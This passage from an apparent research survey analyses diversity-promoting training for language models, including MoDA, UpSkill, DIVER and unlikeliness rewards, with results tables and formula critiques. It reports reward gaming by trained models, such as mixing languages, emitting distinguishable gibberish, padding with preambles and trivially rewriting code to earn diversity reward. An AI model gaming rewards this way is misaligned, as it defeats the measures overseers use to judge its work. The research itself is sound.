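ReDiPO is meant to combine the base model's range of ideas with the instruct model's style. Samuel and colleagues print condensed answers to a request for a monster in a game about a child lost underground. They count ten distinct types of monster in ReDiPO's answers, including a stone spider and a dead child's pet, but the names mostly follow the instruct model's naming pattern. Seven of ReDiPO's monsters have "Glimmer" or "Gloom" in their names, compared with eight of the instruct model's ten and none of the base model's.

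ReDiPO may also have a new habit of using words for broken things. Eight of its ten excerpts contain some form of "fractured", "shattered", "fragment" or "shard", compared with two for the instruct model, two for DPO and none for the base model. Its monsters are made of fractured glass, shattered starlight and cracked obsidian. A difference of eight to two is unlikely to arise by chance, but I chose these words after reading the answers, and the answers all come from one prompt.

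When asked to "Name one style of combat sports", the Llama instruct model answered boxing eight times out of ten. ReDiPO reduced this to four, with wrestling, karate, judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu making up the rest. Eight of ReDiPO's ten answers also describe the sport, while none of the instruct model's do. As with DARLING's wallets, a description can move a repeated answer away from its copies in embedding space. But several of the base model's answers also include explanations, so ReDiPO may have recovered these along with the other sports.

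These descriptions barely affect the average length. On *NoveltyBench*, ReDiPO's Llama answers average 132 words, compared with 131 for the instruct model. For Qwen and OLMo, ReDiPO's answers are about a quarter longer than the instruct model's, but ordinary DPO lengthened them nearly as much or more. The direction of any length effect probably depends on the measure of diversity. DivPO's summed log probabilities favour long answers, while *Diverse, not Short* (2025) warns that standard diversity measures favour short ones, and keeps the two answers in each preference pair within five words of each other in length.

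No one asked readers to judge the style of DivPO's or ReDiPO's answers. The nearest evidence comes from *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), a related method that trains a model to insert passages resembling a base model's writing. Annotators rated its stories as more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. However, readers judging a story's creativity may not notice if many other stories share its vocabulary.

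## Letting answers differ on purpose: numbered roles and lists of answers

When a model writes every answer separately, its answers can differ only by chance. If a request for a metaphor about time also includes a number, the model can learn to write about a river for number 1, a candle for number 2 and so on. Different numbers will then reliably produce different metaphors, even though the model still has no access to its other answers. A model can also write several answers as a list in one response, so that it has the earlier ones in its context when it writes the next.

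Numbers also let a model vary its answers systematically. The model would have to make a new decision on every prompt to choose a different city, book or metaphor for each number, whereas a rule such as "for number 3, write something poetic" works on almost any prompt. Training may therefore attach a style to each number, and that style could serve as a signature.

### Six roles and a quality gate

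MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, trains one model with six system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. The prompts are "You are role 1" through "You are role 6", with no further description of the roles. For each training prompt, the model writes one answer per role, and GRPO compares the six rewards.

An answer's diversity reward is its distance from the nearest of the other five answers, but it counts only if the answer passes a quality gate. To set the gate, the researchers scored five answers from the starting model to the same prompt. The threshold is

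$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, so an answer can pass while being worse than the starting model's average. The diversity term has a weight of 100 and the quality term a weight of 1. Once an answer clears the gate, it probably gains more from being different than from being better.

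Three penalties discourage superficial differences between answers. They apply to answers longer than 512 tokens, answers that mix languages, and formatting faults such as mentioning the role. The paper reports in one sentence, without figures, that when the language penalty was removed, the model in some cases mixed languages to raise its reward, and quality fell. GLM-4-9B, another model trained this way, switched languages so often that the researchers had to raise the penalty sharply.

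### Forty blues and four nights

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning before the answer. All distances are measured between final answers only, with ten answers per prompt, rotating through the roles. The open questions come from the collection used in *Artificial Hivemind*, and MoDA's training did not include the ones in the test.

| Task | Written reasoning | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
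|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | off | 0.132 | 0.482 | – | – |
| NoveltyBench | off | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses | off | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for follow-up papers | off | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| Open questions | on | 0.136 | 0.909 | – | – |
| NoveltyBench | on | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | on | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
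| Ideas for follow-up papers | on | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

Without written reasoning, MoDA clearly beat DivPO, the method that prefers rare good answers, on the open questions, where DivPO scored 0.274. DivPO beat MoDA on follow-up papers, scoring 0.233. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, MoDA named 40 different shades and the starting model named 18. MoDA has only six roles, so at least one of them must have named seven or more shades, which means a role's number does not simply select a stored answer.

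Another prompt was to name a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. Six different books are an improvement, but four of the titles contain "Night" or "Midnight".

The reward gives the model no obvious reason to favour "Night". If anything, a shared word should make the answers more similar and lower their reward. Perhaps "Night" became a likely continuation of "The", and the answers from several roles diverged only after it. That is a guess from a single sample, which the researchers chose to print. There are no answers from an otherwise identical model trained only for quality to compare it with.

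Night also appears in the printed answers to a request for a rum cocktail. Role 2's answer mentions moonlight, role 3's a moonlit lagoon, and role 5's a ghost ship that sails at midnight. Only role 1's answer is a familiar drink, the mojito. The other names, such as "Jungle Drifter" and "Midnight Mallard", look invented and may not help someone who wanted to order one. However, all six of MoDA's recipes contain rum, while three of the starting model's six answers suggested a margarita, which is normally made with tequila.

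In a third sample, a random reply to a chess opening, Role 3 lists five moves and then claims to choose one with a method like rolling a five-sided die, though the model has no die. DARLING's answers about random numbers make a similar claim. Role 4 gives a move for the wrong side.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that the model sometimes develops role-specific patterns of behaviour, but doesn't list them or count how often they occur. The printed samples give mixed support. Role 6 presents its cocktail as "The Archivist of Oasis Prime" and includes a grand library, but its answer about *The Great Gatsby* is an ordinary paragraph of praise.

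### Answers that share almost nothing

With written reasoning, the average embedding distance between answers to the same open question rose to 0.909. Perpendicular embeddings have a distance of 1, so the answers were almost as different as unrelated texts.

Fixed role habits can't explain this by themselves, because answers from the same role must also have differed greatly. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different answers, was 9.04 out of 10. It could not have exceeded 6 if each role had repeated a single answer.

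It is unclear how good these answers were. The paper lists a quality of 76.8% beside them, but that figure is the model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, without any role. The quality score on NoveltyBench is more informative, and it fell from 4.90 to 3.39. That score adds up the scores of the answers and is meant to give more credit for several distinct good ideas than for repeats, so extra variety should have raised it. The drop suggests that the individual answers became considerably worse.

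The scientific hypotheses are evidence against a general breakdown. Their distance rose almost as much, while their quality fell only from 3.93 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. But novelty was one of the three things the judge scored, so higher novelty scores for strange hypotheses could have offset some loss of plausibility. The judge also scored only the hypotheses that a program could extract from the text.

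### How much the numbers add

The researchers also trained several variants without written reasoning, for two passes through the data instead of the four used for the main results. Accuracy in this table is the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with roles | Distance on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, roles in the prompt only | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
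| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |
| MoDA with a single role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| MoDA with written personas | 70.1% | 66.1% | 0.194 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |

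The most important comparison is with the quality-only model, which was no more varied than the starting model. This is good evidence that the diversity reward caused the increase to 0.257.

The numbering had much less effect. A model trained and tested with "You are role 1" on every answer, which leaves it no way to coordinate, reached 0.239, or 86% of MoDA's gain over the quality-only twin. Most of MoDA's variety so far therefore looks like ordinary random variation. Written personas such as "a skeptical analyst" did worse than the single number. Longer training may separate the roles further, since the distance nearly doubled between the two-pass and four-pass versions, but the paper gives no single-role result for the longer run.

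The gate matters more than the numbering. Without any quality reward, the answers were almost perpendicular and accuracy with roles fell to 10.7%, lower than guessing would score on the multiple-choice tests. Summing the two rewards without a gate gave a modest gain at a diversity weight of 1 but the same breakdown at 10 and 100. MoDA also uses a weight of 100, so the gate seems to make such a strong diversity reward usable.

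The gate depends on what the reward model penalises, though. MoDA's version of GLM-4-9B opened answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalise. Removing them raised the model's NoveltyBench quality from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training. A recurring preamble is easy to recognise, but training with a reward model that does not penalise padding could have encouraged it even without a diversity reward, and there is no version of GLM trained only for quality to compare.

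### Numbers that stand for a style

Clearer role habits appeared when researchers rewarded them more directly. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, trained models on GSM8K arithmetic problems with a prefix from "Strategy 1" to "Strategy 5". Besides a reward for correct answers, each answer earned

$$\sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}$$

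where $x$ is the problem, $z$ the strategy number, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the text before it. The reward is high when the text is likely under its own number and unlikely under the others. A token that only one strategy would write earns log 5, or 1.61.

Shah and colleagues intended this sum to estimate mutual information, which here means how much the text reveals about the number. With five equally common numbers, mutual information cannot exceed 1.61 units, however long the text. Yet the average reward reached about 8 in two of the Qwen runs. The formula compares the five strategies at each token, so it can reward the same difference repeatedly. A style that persists through the whole answer is therefore an easy way to increase the reward.

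Most of the habits that Shah and colleagues describe are of this kind. In one Llama model, strategy 1 was often chaotic and self-referential, strategy 2 gave clean steps, strategy 3 began by restating the problem, and strategy 4 was long-winded. Strategy 5 resembled strategy 2. Strategy 1 solved 54.6% of problems, while the other four each solved between 72% and 79%. In a Qwen model, some strategies answered in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax.

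These differences rarely change the mathematics. Shah and colleagues observed that token-level differences tend to reflect formatting or paraphrase. They print two solutions to a laundry problem, and both divide 400 by 4, divide 400 by 2 and subtract. One also names an unknown, $D$, and solves $4D = 400$. In some failed runs, the strategies became different kinds of gibberish that were easy to tell apart.

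The method still helped the Qwen and Llama models a little. With five attempts, one per strategy, the best Qwen model solved 93.0% of problems at least once, compared with 89.8% for the best model trained on correctness alone. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 93.2%. A smaller model did clearly worse with the method, solving 60.6% compared with 75.6%. Training with 10 or 20 strategies did not improve this measure further.

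Neither MoDA nor UpSkill requires a number to mean the same thing across prompts, since both compare answers to one prompt at a time. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out that hidden labels in general can separate strategies on each problem without keeping a stable meaning across problems. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by sorting the training data by strategy and attaching a prefix to each part, so the researchers decide what each label means. It uses no diversity reward.

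### Hidden until someone supplies a role

A habit tied to a role could be hard to find in ordinary use. The model trained only on MoDA's diversity reward is an extreme example. It failed almost every benchmark question when given a role, but scored 61.1% without one, close to the starting model's 62.9%. Someone who tested it only without a role would see little sign of the damage.

However, a model with normal accuracy may still write differently from normal. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports no measure of variety or style without roles, so its results don't show whether the moonlit cocktails also appear there. According to the paper, leaving out the role recovers the model's standard behaviour, but its benchmark results suggest this is only roughly true. Without a role, MoDA raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 22.2% to 57.9%, and on HellaSwag,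 a test of everyday inference, from 48.4% to 73.4%. Every answer in MoDA's training came with a role, yet the training also changed answers given without one, and habits of style could carry over in the same way.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could collect answers from MoDA and its quality-only counterpart without assigning roles, then check both sets for the openings, invented names and favourite words that the roles produce.

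A company could instead add a random role to every conversation without showing it to the user. Each person would see one answer, perhaps a slightly theatrical one, and only someone who compared many conversations could see the six styles. Lists can be hidden too. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to propose several candidate solutions in its reasoning, choose one and then work it out, and it rewards diversity among the candidates. Anyone who saw only the final answer would not see the list.

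### Several answers in one response

A varied list is weak evidence of diversity training, because simply asking for a list already produces varied answers. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) that listing answers in one pass, or generating them one after another with the earlier ones in view, gave more diversity than sampling them separately, at comparable quality. Geng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) that a simple request for a list often beat more elaborate existing methods, once they had tuned the list's length. They caution that items become poor or redundant when the list gets too long.

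Training can reward a list of answers as a whole. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per response and rewarded it for the number that were correct. If two answers were identical, the whole response earned nothing. A second version also stated its confidence in each answer and lost reward for the average squared error of its confidence scores. The comparison models learned to give one answer.

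| Task and training | Correct answers per set of three | Distinct answers | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, single-answer training, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.99 | 42% |
| Diagnosis, multi-answer training | 0.79 | 1.00 | 42% |
| Code, single-answer training, asked for three | 0.95 | 1.93 | 35% |
| Code, multi-answer training | 1.35 | 2.98 | 49% |

Distinct answers are reported as a share of the set for diagnosis and as a count out of three for code. When asked for three diagnoses, the single-answer model already gave almost entirely distinct answers, so the training made the lists more accurate but hardly more varied. The single-answer model was also right more often (50% of the time) when it gave only one diagnosis.

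The lists repeat one another, so training on lists seems to have partly replaced a stock answer with a stock list. Puri and colleagues drew ten lists of three for each patient and found about 8 different diagnoses among the 30, compared with about 4 in 30 single answers. Each diagnosis appeared in nearly four of the ten lists on average. For one patient, the versions trained with and without confidence figures both listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis, in that order, although pulmonary embolism is not among the nine diagnoses that the dataset accepts.

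The trained model also tends to put its most likely answer first, although the basic reward ignores order. On trivia questions with one right answer and missing information, its first answer was correct 19% of the time, and its second and third together added only 8 percentage points. The untrained model showed the same pattern when asked for three answers, at 17% and 3 points, so the tendency predates the training.

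In both printed medical examples, the confidence figures add up to exactly 1 (0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 in one, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 in the other), although several diagnoses can be correct at once and the reward doesn't require that total. On the trivia questions, the reward does forbid totals above 1, but the right answer is among the three less than 30% of the time, so a well-calibrated total would usually be far lower. Puri and colleagues found that the model's totals still tended towards 1, which they attribute to a prior habit that training failed to remove. By contrast, the reward in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) penalises any list that is not a valid probability distribution. A total of 1 could therefore be caused by the reward in one model and persist despite it in another.

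Code provides the best candidate for a trace of the training itself, since the number of distinct programs rose from 1.93 to 2.98 out of three. Two programs count as distinct if their syntax trees differ, and a printed example suggests that a small change can be enough. The task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first program converts both numbers to text and compares the lengths. The second counts digits by repeatedly dividing by ten, and gives the wrong result for 0 and 5 because it finds no digits in 0. The third does the same as the first, but stores the text in two variables before comparing the lengths. The model would have lost its whole reward for any exact repeat, so rewriting the first program was an easy way to fill the third place.

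## Bonuses for unlikely or unfamiliar solutions in mathematics

Researchers use novelty bonuses in mathematics to encourage new solution methods, but what a bonus rewards in practice depends on how they measure novelty.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Seven pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and the eighth adds up each block of ten first. A bonus for low probability goes to the solution the model was least likely to write, which could be the eighth or an oddly worded version of the pairing. A bonus for distance from the rest of the group should go to the eighth, if the measure detects the difference in method. A bonus for distance from a memory of past outputs also goes to the eighth the first time its method appears, but not the hundredth time.

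We therefore expect rewarding low probability to produce odd wording and rewarding group distance to produce unusual methods, or unusual notation if the measure doesn't distinguish method from notation. A memory-based bonus should make the model's habits drift during training, because each new solution stops earning the bonus once it becomes familiar.

### Rewarding unlikely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They trained it on about 9,600 theorems and sampled 32 proofs of each. After ordinary GRPO training, the model proved more new theorems than the starting model when both had a few attempts, but fewer when both had hundreds. GRPO tended to reinforce correct proofs that were already likely and almost never reinforced the least likely ones.

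Unlikely proofs matter when a model can try many times. If a proof has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 512 attempts is 63%. Raising the chance per attempt by a fifth increases this to 70%. The same relative increase makes practically no difference for a proof that already appears in half of all attempts.

He and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for likely proofs:

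$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{32-\text{rank}_i}{32}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, and the most likely of the 32 proofs has rank 0. The reward for a valid proof therefore ranges from 0.75 for the most likely to about 0.99 for the least likely.

They skip groups in which all the proofs succeed or all fail, and argue that correctness therefore still decides whether training makes a proof more or less likely. This isn't quite true for easy theorems. If 31 of the 32 proofs are valid and the least likely one fails, the average reward is 0.84. The 12 most likely valid proofs score below that average, so GRPO would make them less likely even though they are correct.

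The table shows how many training theorems each model proved at least once in 32 attempts. Each theorem came up only once, so the model had not trained on it before those attempts. The second column gives the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the third gives the number of times the trainer reused each batch of proofs.

| Training | Penalty | Uses per batch | Theorems proved |
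|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

The best model proved 205 more theorems than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. A model with the same other two changes, but rewarded only for quality, proved 148 more, so the unlikeliness reward added 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the total. Reusing a batch helps because GRPO limits how much it can raise a proof's probability at once. When the likely proofs reach that limit, the remaining updates go to the unlikely ones.

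The reward had a clearer effect on variety. In the best model, the number of unique proofs fell at first and then recovered, while in the other runs it kept falling. He et al. suggest that the reward penalised the dominant proofs until others could return, and the calculation for easy theorems supports this explanation.

However, they counted unique proofs without checking whether the methods differed. Two proofs that differ only in their comments or variable names can both pass Lean, so proofs counted as unique may contain the same argument. The ranking also uses the probability of the whole text, which falls with each added token, so a longer version of a common proof can count as unlikely. Lean prevents invalid proofs from earning the reward, but a valid proof can still earn it by being needlessly unusual.

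### The same reward on school arithmetic

Chen and colleagues compared DQO, their method for rewarding spread in meaning, with the unlikeliness reward. They also tested an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if they are equal. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$, so an entropy bonus also rewards unlikeliness, but it acts on the model's probabilities as a whole instead of ranking individual answers.

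The table gives the results on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, including one of the stronger DQO settings. Distinct-4 again measures how varied the wording is.

| Training | Distinct-4 | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO, standard | 0.42 | 91.2% |
| DQO, doubled weight and 0.1 identity | 0.88 | 91.3% |

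The unlikeliness reward greatly increased the variety of wording, but the model solved fewer problems in ten attempts. If the new wording had reflected useful new methods, the model should have solved more. Wording can vary this much without reducing the number of problems solved in ten attempts. The model trained with DQO at its stronger setting varied its wording just as much and solved 91.3% of them, although it was less accurate on single attempts.

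The difference between this result and the Lean result may come from how the researchers scored quality. An invalid Lean proof gets no reward, however unlikely it is, whereas the graded scores that Chen and colleagues used for arithmetic would let a wrong solution gain reward for being unlikely. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) used the unlikeliness reward on GSM8K with an automatic checker and a larger model, and report no similar breakdown, which is consistent with this explanation. But graded scores can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also used a reward model on the Dolly instructions, and there the unlikeliness reward performed about as well as DQO.

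The entropy bonus had nearly the opposite results. On GSM8K, the model trained with it solved the most problems in ten attempts, but its wording barely changed. On Dolly, the bonus increased distinct-4 from 0.64 to 0.75, but the average quality score fell from 5.65 to 4.71. An entropy bonus is unlikely to leave a recognisable signature, because raising the sampling temperature spreads out the probabilities in much the same way.

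### DIVER's formulas

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compares each solution with the others in its group of eight. One version measures how few word sequences they share. Another calculates the proportion of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the others. The second is closer to the mathematics, but it still compares text, so a rearranged equation could count as new.

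DIVER presents its reward as potential-based shaping, a technique that adds rewards during training without changing which behaviour is best. At each step, the model gains or loses reward according to the change in a score called the potential. DIVER uses diversity as the potential and sets it to zero for the question, so the changes add up to a single bonus for the diversity of the finished solution.

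The paper claims that this bonus cannot change which behaviour is best. For a text that ends, this is guaranteed only if every finished solution has the same potential, which is not the case in DIVER. If two solutions are equally correct, the more unusual one therefore earns more reward. The method is designed to do this, but it means the theorem doesn't protect against reward hacking.

DIVER caps the diversity score at 0.65 and gives it a weight of 0.1, which falls during training, so the bonus can never exceed 0.065, compared with 1 for a correct answer. If all eight solutions are correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still turn tiny differences in the bonus into large updates. The cap helps by giving the same bonus to all solutions that score 0.65 or more. Solutions could often reach the cap with the word-sequence measure, since the trained model's average score was 0.70.

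The tests support the rule that only correct solutions can earn the bonus. Without this rule, accuracy fell, and a length penalty kept solutions from growing much longer but didn't restore accuracy, so length was not the only problem. Changing the weight of the bonus had little effect, and the tests didn't include changes to the cap.

The researchers also measured diversity in only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens. Accuracy was highest when they used the whole solution, although this leaves the most room for padding after the answer. The higher accuracy suggests that the later parts contained some useful variety, but it doesn't show how much was padding.

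The comparison with other training methods is more surprising. "Clip-higher" GRPO raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. DIVER uses the same higher limit, so the clip-higher model is close to a version of DIVER rewarded only for quality. Pass@k training rewards a group of attempts for containing at least one correct answer. In the table, higher embedding similarity means less variety, and accuracy is averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

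| Training | Word-sequence diversity | Formula diversity | Embedding similarity | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher GRPO | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.841 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| DIVER | 0.702 | 0.477 | 0.881 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Entropy method | 0.549 | 0.294 | 0.954 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Pass@k training | 0.441 | 0.200 | 0.967 | 41.5% | 56.3% |

DIVER was more accurate than the closely matched clip-higher GRPO model but less varied on all three measures. The GRPO model's extra variety may have come from wrong solutions, since there are many ways to get a problem wrong. The paper reports that this model's entropy rose too much late in training, which would fit this explanation. Measuring diversity among correct solutions alone would test it. The figures don't show that DIVER's reward made the final model more varied.

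The paper's text measures rank the methods in the same order as embeddings do, and the paper concludes from this that the measures capture meaningful diversity. But embeddings also respond to changes in wording and notation, so the agreement can't show that the solutions take different approaches.

One printed example problem calls a list of $k$ real numbers special if the product of its numbers equals the square of each one, and asks for the smallest $k \geq 3$ that gives 2,009 special lists. Both of DIVER's solutions find that each number is 1 or −1 and that an even number of them are negative. They count $2^{k-1}$ such lists and correctly answer 12.

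The solutions differ only in how they justify the count. One uses the fact that changing a single sign turns an even number of negatives into an odd number, so half of all lists qualify. The other adds the binomial coefficients for even numbers of negatives. Both final counts omit the all-zero list, but this doesn't affect the answer. The solutions are closer to two proofs of one step than to two ways of solving the problem.

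The printed solutions from the other models are all wrong, so the example is better evidence of DIVER's accuracy than of its variety. On the hardest tests, however, DIVER's advantage persists over many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DIVER solved 26 (86.7%), compared with 24 (80.0%) for the starting model and 23 (76.7%) for clip-higher GRPO.

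### Distance in a model's own representations

A model's internal activity might reveal differences in method that shared words and formulas miss. Tuyls and colleagues average the model's final-layer activity over a solution to get a vector $h_i$, and add a bonus proportional to

$$b_i = h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

The sum covers every solution in the group, including the one being scored. If $\lambda$ is very small, a solution unlike any other earns close to 1, and each of four identical solutions earns about 1/4. This resembles an inverse-frequency reward, except that solutions don't have to fall into separate categories. But if $\lambda$ is too small, even slight differences in wording could earn almost the full bonus, because the vectors have 512 dimensions and a group contains far fewer solutions.

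Tuyls and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this method, ordinary GRPO and the unlikeliness reward. At 256 attempts, the unlikeliness model had used 2.1 to 4.1 times as many attempts as the new model needed for the same result, and the GRPO model 3.2 to 13.4 times as many. On AIME 2024, for example, the new model needed 80 attempts to match the GRPO model's result at 256. The unlikeliness model did slightly better than the new one on that test up to about 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

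To see how the solutions had also changed, they took one solution to each MATH test question from each model and calculated its average log probability per token under the starting model. GRPO's solutions were more likely than the starting model's own, while the new method's were less likely. This is good evidence that the two methods changed the model in different directions, and averaging per token prevents length alone from producing the effect.

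Tuyls and colleagues interpret the low likelihood as novelty. It could reflect new methods, but unusual phrasing or a higher sampling temperature would have the same effect. In a separate experiment, they used the same measure of difference to select varied solutions from a large pool without further training. The selection failed when they generated the pool at high temperature. They suspect that incoherent solutions looked novel without being correct, and similar errors could affect the bonus during training.

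*DRA-GRPO* (2025) also uses representations, but takes them from a separate embedding model. It reduces the reward for solutions that resemble the rest of their group. One example compares two solutions that both reach the answer 2,419. The first is concise and based on formulas, while the second works through examples and checks itself. Their quality rewards are close, at 2.782 and 2.855.

The paper describes this as a difference in reasoning style. Both solutions came from ordinary GRPO training, so they illustrate what the method is meant to reward, not its effects. A model that learned to vary more in this way might just alternate between writing like a textbook and thinking aloud.

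### Remembering earlier solutions

All the methods so far compare a solution with the current model or the current group. Memory-based bonuses also use a record of what the model wrote earlier. Curiosity-driven test generation, developed in 2024 to train one model to write varied test questions for another, has roughly this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \lambda_1 \log \pi(y) + \lambda_2\, N(y, M)\right]$$

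The first two terms reward quality and keep the model close to its reference version, and the third is an entropy bonus. $N(y,M)$ measures how novel the text $y$ is compared with the earlier outputs in memory $M$.

Related ideas have since appeared in work on reasoning. Tuyls and colleagues cite count-based bonuses, one of which counts outcomes, and random network distillation. In the latter, a network learns to predict the output of a second, randomly initialised network on the texts it has seen. Its errors are larger on unfamiliar texts, so the error can serve as a novelty bonus. Tuyls and colleagues clear their own record after each batch, so a solution can earn the full bonus again in a later batch.

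If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th use of a method, the first use earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the model is likely to drift towards methods it has used less. As all the feasible methods become familiar, the bonus shrinks and the quality reward dominates again. The final model might then show little sign of the bonus. A bonus based on a distance-based memory may not fade in the same way, because the model could always find a stranger way to write a familiar solution.

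Researchers could test for drift by saving the model at regular intervals and tracking the methods and phrases it uses most often. An outsider with only the finished model would see at most the last stage of the drift.

### Sorting solutions by method

Some researchers have looked beyond distinct text and pass@k. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* sorted DQO's solutions by strategy and found no reliable advantage over GRPO. Duan and Thomson (2026) made a similar comparison in *ROAM-GRPO* and did find more methods, but their training was more direct than a novelty bonus.

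They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 1,000 hard MATH problems. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem were correct, they showed it the start of a typical solution, labelled "Method 1", and had it write a different "Method 2". A larger model checked that the new solution was sound and distinct. They then trained the model to imitate the most distinct valid solution, and also one of its original solutions to preserve the usual method.

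After training, Claude Opus 5.5 grouped 16 solutions per problem by their main idea. On MATH, it counted 0.25 more correct methods per problem with the new training than with GRPO. The difference was 0.10 on harder problems from Omni-MATH, where the new training began only after 5,000 steps of GRPO. When wrong solutions were also counted, the differences rose to 0.84 and 0.65, so most of the extra methods did not lead to a correct answer. Duan and Thomson don't report how closely Claude's grouping matches that of human mathematicians.

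The gain among correct solutions is small but fairly convincing, because the new model found more correct methods despite being less accurate. Trained with the new method from the start, the model solved 55.5% of MATH problems in one attempt after 6,000 steps, compared with 69.7% for GRPO. At their best checkpoints, the two models solved about the same share in 16 attempts (89.8% and 91.0%).

In one printed example, a MATH problem, all 16 GRPO solutions differentiate a function directly. Most of the new model's solutions do the same, but one takes logarithms first and another uses a substitution. On another problem, every GRPO solution relies on recognising the equation of a circle, while one of the new model's solutions uses the discriminant instead. The usual method still dominates in both cases, so a reader would have to see many solutions to notice the difference.

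This training could also have left a much more obvious trace. A model asked for a second method may write that it is taking "a different approach", and training on such solutions could make it do so even when nobody has mentioned a first method. Duan and Thomson designed the prompt to discourage such remarks and removed any solutions that still contained them.

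## What stays the same in stories after diversity training

A story can change its characters and setting while its events unfold as before. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, examined two features that can stay the same in this way: a story's emotional arc (how its mood rises and falls) and its opening type (how it begins). Variety in both collapsed even when the model had gone through post-training meant to preserve diversity.

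The paper's abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the models or the training methods. The result suggests that story arcs can stay uniform after diversity training, but it doesn't show how uniform they were or whether a matching model trained only for quality would have produced more uniform ones.

A mismatch between levels of the story is a better candidate for a trace of the diversity reward than a uniform arc alone, which the twin would probably have too. The model might vary whatever its reward measures, such as wording, names and settings, while its plots stay as uniform as a collapsed model's. It would then carry the signatures of both kinds of training. Ordinary models can show a milder form of this mismatch. In the Olmo 3 tracing study, for instance, Think's stories gained distinct word sequences but lost variety in meaning. The mismatch would therefore count as a trace only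 if it were clearly larger than the twin's.

Two invented stories show what it could look like:

> Fog lay over the canals of Delft. Hendrik had not opened the pottery since his brother's burial. On the ninth morning, behind the cold kiln, he found a half-painted tile with a thumbprint in the glaze. He held it until it was warm, and wept. Then he lit the fire and finished the bird.

> Dust lay over the landing pads of Port Okoro. "I'm not running a noodle bar without my sister," said Bibi. "You have told me that for nine days," said the robot cook. "There's a note under the counter." Bibi read it out: "More salt, you coward." She laughed until she cried. "Fine," she said. "Heat the oil."

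Both stories open by describing the air over a place. In each, someone whose sibling has died has stopped working, finds something the sibling left behind, cries and goes back to work. But the stories share no names or settings, and they differ in period, style and tone.

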